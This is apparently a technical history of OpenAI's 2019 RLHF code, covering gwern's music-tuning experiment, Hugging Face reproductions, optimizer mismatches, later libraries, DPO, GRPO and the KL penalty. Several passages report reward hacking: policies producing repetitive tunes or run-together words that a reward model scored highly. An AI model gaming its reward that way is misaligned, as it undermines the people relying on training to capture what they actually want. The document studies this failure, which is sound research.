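*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by gwern, describes the most detailed early attempt to use the code for something new. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he tried to improve a small GPT-2 that wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text. He had started with poetry but gave up after a few rounds because poems took too long to rate and each failed in its own way. The problem was often the poem's meaning, which he doubted a reward model could learn from simple comparisons.

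Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain periods, so at first every music sample scored −1. The policy could not learn which tunes were better until he removed the rule that penalized samples without a period.

He then went through about 23 rounds of training and rating, listening to two tunes at a time for about ten seconds each. This took more than 40 hours and produced 7,429 ratings, a slight overcount because he recorded each tie as two ratings. In the final test, he compared tunes from the tuned and original models without knowing which was which. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his page says 46%). Two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in ten, so the test shows no improvement and no clear harm. The models also used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

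The policy kept producing obviously bad tunes that the reward model scored highly, usually one note or phrase repeated to the end. When gwern added ratings against one pattern, the next run, which could take a day, would settle on another. He was surprised that the reward model missed such plain repetition. He restored OpenAI's stronger KL penalty, but the policy still collapsed, and more suddenly.

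Gwern mainly blames having too few ratings for such a subtle judgment. He also suspects his training settings and the way he chose pairs. OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same text, while his pairs were unrelated tunes that differed in many ways, so each choice gave less information about what made a tune good. Someone who is evidently Gwern later commented under nostalgebraist's post that larger models might have learned more from the same ratings. Poor labeling seems a less likely cause, since he was rating tunes for his own taste.

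Another possible cause is gwern's automatic ratings. To save time, a script marked tunes as losers if they failed to play or contained a known bad pattern, and these ratings made up about 71% of his 25,508 total. He worries that they taught the reward model to spot broken notation instead of good music. His published script also has an error he doesn't mention. When both tunes are broken, it records a win for the second instead of a tie, which adds random choices to the training data.

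The KL controller may also have contributed. gwern's two consumer GPUs limited him to batches of 18 tunes, while OpenAI used 512 responses. With 18, each batch can raise β by at most 0.036%, so doubling it takes about 1,900 batches instead of 68. His learning rate was a tenth of OpenAI's, which partly offsets this, but the policy still had many more updates in which it could collapse before the penalty grew strong enough to prevent it.

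gwern blames the method as well as his own setup. PPO treats the reward model as a black box that only returns scores. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how to change a tune to raise its score. He proposes improving tunes directly this way, without PPO. The program works on the numerical form of a tune, however, and the result may not convert back into valid notation, as he acknowledges. It could also find flaws in the reward model, although he expects it to find many at once instead of one per day.

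He also suspects that the reward model learned to tell the two tunes in each pair apart without learning what makes music good in general. The reward model in OpenAI's code scores each response separately and the higher score always wins, so its preferences can't be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But the scores can still depend on superficial features of the training pairs, and the repetitive tunes suggest that his model's scores did.

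## The PyTorch reproduction and later RLHF libraries

By 2023, OpenAI's code had become hard to run. Costa Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra got it working again that year, then rebuilt it in PyTorch and JAX, which had largely replaced TensorFlow 1.x in research. They describe both efforts in an October 2023 Hugging Face post.

### Running the original again

The first obstacle was hardware. OpenAI's code splits each batch across eight GPUs and has no gradient accumulation, which would let a single GPU process a large batch in pieces. One GPU therefore runs out of memory, and so do eight 16 GB Nvidia V100s. The code couldn't run on the newer A100 because TensorFlow 1.x is incompatible with the CUDA software that GPU needs. Running it therefore required eight 32 GB V100s. According to Hugging Face, only Amazon offered such a machine, at $31.21 an hour.

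The second obstacle was that some of OpenAI's text files were corrupt or missing, so Huang's team substituted similar public datasets. Their version of BookCorpus comes as single lowercase sentences with spaces around the punctuation, and they switched off the rule that excerpts must begin and end at a period. One entire query in the logs is "it was n't remarkable ; it was awful ." OpenAI's human labels came from longer excerpts, so the reward model was trained on a different kind of query from the ones it later scored.

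Both codebases used the same substitutes, so the comparison is fair. Their learning curves were nearly identical on the sentiment and description tasks. vwxyzjn ran ten random seeds per task, starting from the 124M GPT-2, and plotted 17 quantities, including the score, the KL, β and the losses. An important mistake in the PyTorch version would probably have shown up in at least one of these plots.

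However, the scores in these curves come from the reward model, and the team didn't ask anyone to judge the text. The reproduction shows that the new code trains in the same way as OpenAI's, but it doesn't test the 2019 finding that people preferred the tuned model's stories.

Matching the curves required overriding several defaults. Hugging Face's text generator stops at an end-of-text marker, while OpenAI's does not. PyTorch's variance function divides by one less than the number of values, while TensorFlow's divides by the number of values. In the post's nine-number example, PyTorch gives a variance of 0.075 and TensorFlow gives 0.067. Across the 12,288 tokens in one of OpenAI's batches, the results differ by less than 0.01%.

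### The Adam difference

One mismatch was harder to find. Both versions used Adam, an optimizer that calculates how far to move each weight in the network. Adam divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero and also shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients are tiny.

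Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them early in training. PyTorch adds ε after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before. With m and v as the corrected averages, α as the learning rate and t as the number of updates, the steps are:

PyTorch: α × m / ( √v + ε )

TensorFlow: α × m / ( √v + ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ) )

β₂ sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. At its usual value of 0.999, the square root in the TensorFlow formula is 0.032 on the first update, so PyTorch's effective ε is about 3% of TensorFlow's. The ratio rises to 31% after 100 updates and 80% after 1,000.

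If ε and a weight's first gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch's Adam moves the weight by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow's moves it by 3%. With the same ε and a gradient of 0.001, they move it by 99% and 76%. PyTorch therefore takes larger steps at the start of training, mainly for weights with small gradients.

To isolate the effect, Huang's team recorded queries, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them with each version of Adam. Hugging Face gives these measurements after two epochs:

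| Measurement | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Tokens affected by PPO's clip | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The KL was about six times too large with PyTorch's Adam. Replacing the optimizer removed nearly all the excess, which is strong evidence that the optimizer was the cause.

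Performance was roughly the same with either version of Adam on the 124M GPT-2, but on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, PyTorch's version produced much bigger spikes in score and KL. In one sentiment run the KL reached 17.5, almost three times the target of 6. OpenAI's controller does little to limit such a spike because it can raise β by only about 1% per batch.

Huang's team also wondered whether the larger updates might explain the negative KL values that RLHF users sometimes see. Larger updates can be only part of the explanation, because true KL is never negative and a persistently negative estimate also requires a mismatch between the policy that generated the text and the probabilities used to score it.

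### A summarization run without the copying

The team also tried the TL;DR task but abandoned it. A run took almost four days, with GPU utilization of only about 30%, and would cost roughly $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the summaries did not show the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had found. Hugging Face attributes this to some kind of overfitting.

The PyTorch rewrite is probably not the cause, because the team filed this log with its runs of OpenAI's original code. The labels are a more likely cause. The post does not name the label file, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had collected those labels offline or online. Either way, the public code cannot gather new labels during training, so the reward model stayed fixed, whereas OpenAI had retrained its reward model 19 times while training the summarizer that copied.

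The model was also about a sixth the size of OpenAI's, and the Reddit posts probably came from a substitute dataset. With so many differences, the failed run is weak evidence about whether the 2019 result was sound, but it suggests that the public release is not enough to reproduce that result.

### OpenAI's 2020 revision

OpenAI had reworked its summarization method by then. In a 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO and the KL penalty but changed much of the rest. OpenAI released the project's code and data as *summarize-from-feedback*.

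Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, and a pair could include the human-written reference. With two options, the 2019 loss simplifies to

loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

(The 2020 paper prints this without the minus sign, the same slip as in 2019.)

The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement is 50% with two options, but the gap between labelers and researchers had closed.

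Stiennon and colleagues also changed the training. They started the policy from a model already trained to imitate human summaries, and the KL penalty measured distance from that model. They replaced the value head with a separate network, initialized from the reward model, so that its early updates could not damage the policy.

People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The researchers also checked that their models were not merely copying more. But they changed the labeling, the model size and the starting point together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

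OpenAI released 64,832 of the Reddit comparisons but described the accompanying code as inference code, for running the finished models. The 2019 repository remained the best public guide to the reinforcement learning loop.

### Reproducing the 2020 results

Huang and a larger group reproduced OpenAI's later summarization work in Hugging Face's *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They trained openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size. They had to infer some of OpenAI's steps. For example, they suspected that a summary without an end-of-text marker received a fixed score of −1, as a story without a period did in the 2019 code. This rule would make sense because the reward model learns to score summaries only at the end marker, so its output for an unfinished summary is meaningless.

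Larger models did better throughout. Reward models agreed with human choices in the validation data 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, from smallest to largest. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B policy beat the human references in nearly 80% of comparisons, and both larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. GPT-3.5 is an imperfect substitute for human judges and also seemed to favor longer summaries, although the PPO models still beat the supervised ones among summaries of similar length.

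The group tested reward whitening, one of the 2019 choices. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but at equal length the models performed about the same with or without it. Hugging Face therefore lists it as optional.

The group used a fixed β of 0.05 instead of the adaptive controller. In two of the 1B runs, the KL rose to about 50 and 85, and the policy began running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, but both runs had higher total rewards than the runs that did not collapse. At this β, a KL of 85 subtracts only 4.25 points from the total reward, which the reward model's scores more than offset. The 2019 controller would have kept raising β, but they did not test whether that would have prevented the collapse.

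### Borrowed code and borrowed design

Huang's team intended the 2023 reproduction for teaching and referred people with larger projects to TRL. *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020) links to OpenAI's 2019 paper and code as the basis for its PPO implementation.

CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, or trlX, extended RLHF to models of 20 billion parameters and more. Its developers thank von Werra for TRL, which "initially inspired" their library. This is good evidence that TRL influenced trlX, but only indirect evidence that OpenAI's code did.

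The KL controller is easier to trace because OpenAI's code uses a horizon where the paper has a constant. verl, a library from ByteDance, has an AdaptiveKLController class whose description cites the paper, but its formula matches OpenAI's code, including the limits of −0.2 and 0.2. The formula probably came through TRL, since the file has a Hugging Face copyright line and verl's developers say they adapted the advantage calculation from TRL's PPO trainer.

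TorchRL, PyTorch's own reinforcement learning library, and LightRFT also include the controller. TorchRL's developers cite OpenAI's train_policy.py as the source of their version, and LightRFT's developers credit the 2019 paper for theirs. The idea of adjusting β is older. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert traces it to the 2017 PPO paper, which described doubling or halving the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. In 2019, OpenAI contributed a more gradual adjustment and a working implementation for language models.

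OpenRLHF, another widely used library, shows why similar features do not prove borrowing. Its *RL Training Guide* covers an adaptive controller, a KL penalty in the reward and normalized advantages without crediting the 2019 work. The library can also give a fixed negative reward, such as −0.5, to any response that reaches the length limit. This closely resembles OpenAI's penalty for a missing period, but OpenRLHF attributes it to ProRL, a much later training recipe.

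In 2026, the two libraries still supported most of the 2019 design:

| 2019 feature | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller for β | Optional, credited to the 2019 paper | Optional |
| KL penalty in the reward | Optional, off by default | On by default, with a coefficient of 0.01 |
| Whitened advantages in PPO | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Whitened rewards | Not part of the advantage calculation | Optional running normalization of scores |

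TRL has moved further from its origins. According to Lambert, version 0.11.4 still had the adaptive controller, but the developers deleted it when they rewrote the library.

### What DPO and GRPO keep

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes reinforcement learning from the process. It starts from the earlier formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the score gives

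r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on x

When two responses answer the same query, the last term cancels, so DPO can put the policy's own log ratios into the two-way loss above and train directly on human choices. It doesn't need a separate reward model, a value head or new samples.

DPO keeps the reference model and β but moves β into the loss, which can make large differences in score hard to learn. At β = 0.05, for DPO to score one response a point higher than another, their log ratios must differ by 20 nats, a factor of about 485 million in relative probability. A reward model can make the same change by adjusting its output layer. In Hugging Face's 2024 comparison, DPO predicted human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models at all three sizes, and Hugging Face suggests this difference as one reason.

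Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps reinforcement learning but drops the value head. For each query, the policy writes several responses, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are about 1.35, 0, −1.05 and −0.30. Like PPO, GRPO clips the probability ratios. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, while PPO estimates one for each token.

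The rescaling resembles OpenAI's whitening, but it covers the responses to one query instead of a whole batch. The responses to an easy query therefore can't all score well.

GRPO also usually moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss so that it still applies to individual tokens. The GRPO function in verl sums a response's token rewards before normalizing them, so a penalty in the reward would no longer act token by token.

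For that term, OpenRLHF recommends an estimator called k3. If d is a token's log ratio, k3 is e^(−d) − 1 + d, which is never negative. In the earlier example from the Hugging Face post, the comma had a log ratio of −0.3315 and received a small bonus under OpenAI's penalty. Under k3, it receives a small penalty of 0.062 before multiplication by β.

### The KL penalty in 2026

Many recent training recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that most teams went back to a small fixed β, or to none. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model. Hugging Face's TRL settings for reproducing recent papers include a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek's R1 method and 0 for GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

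Part of the reason is that reasoning models often train on problems where a program can check the answer, and such a check is much harder to exploit than a reward model. The penalty still has some value on these problems. When Lambert and his colleagues trained TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to 0 in the final recipe.

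The bigger problem was a different kind of drift, between the policy that generates the text and the one being trained. Modern systems usually generate responses with a fast inference engine and update the policy in separate software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In TMax, training became less stable once the model took more than ten turns on a task. Newer methods therefore limit the drift, often by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much. OpenRLHF added one such method, FlashREINFORCE, in September 2026.

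The original reason for the KL penalty still applies when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. OpenRLHF's examples use a larger KL coefficient in that case. The coefficient is 0.01 in the example that trains against a learned reward model and 0.00001 in the one for math problems with checkable answers, which applies the penalty in the loss.
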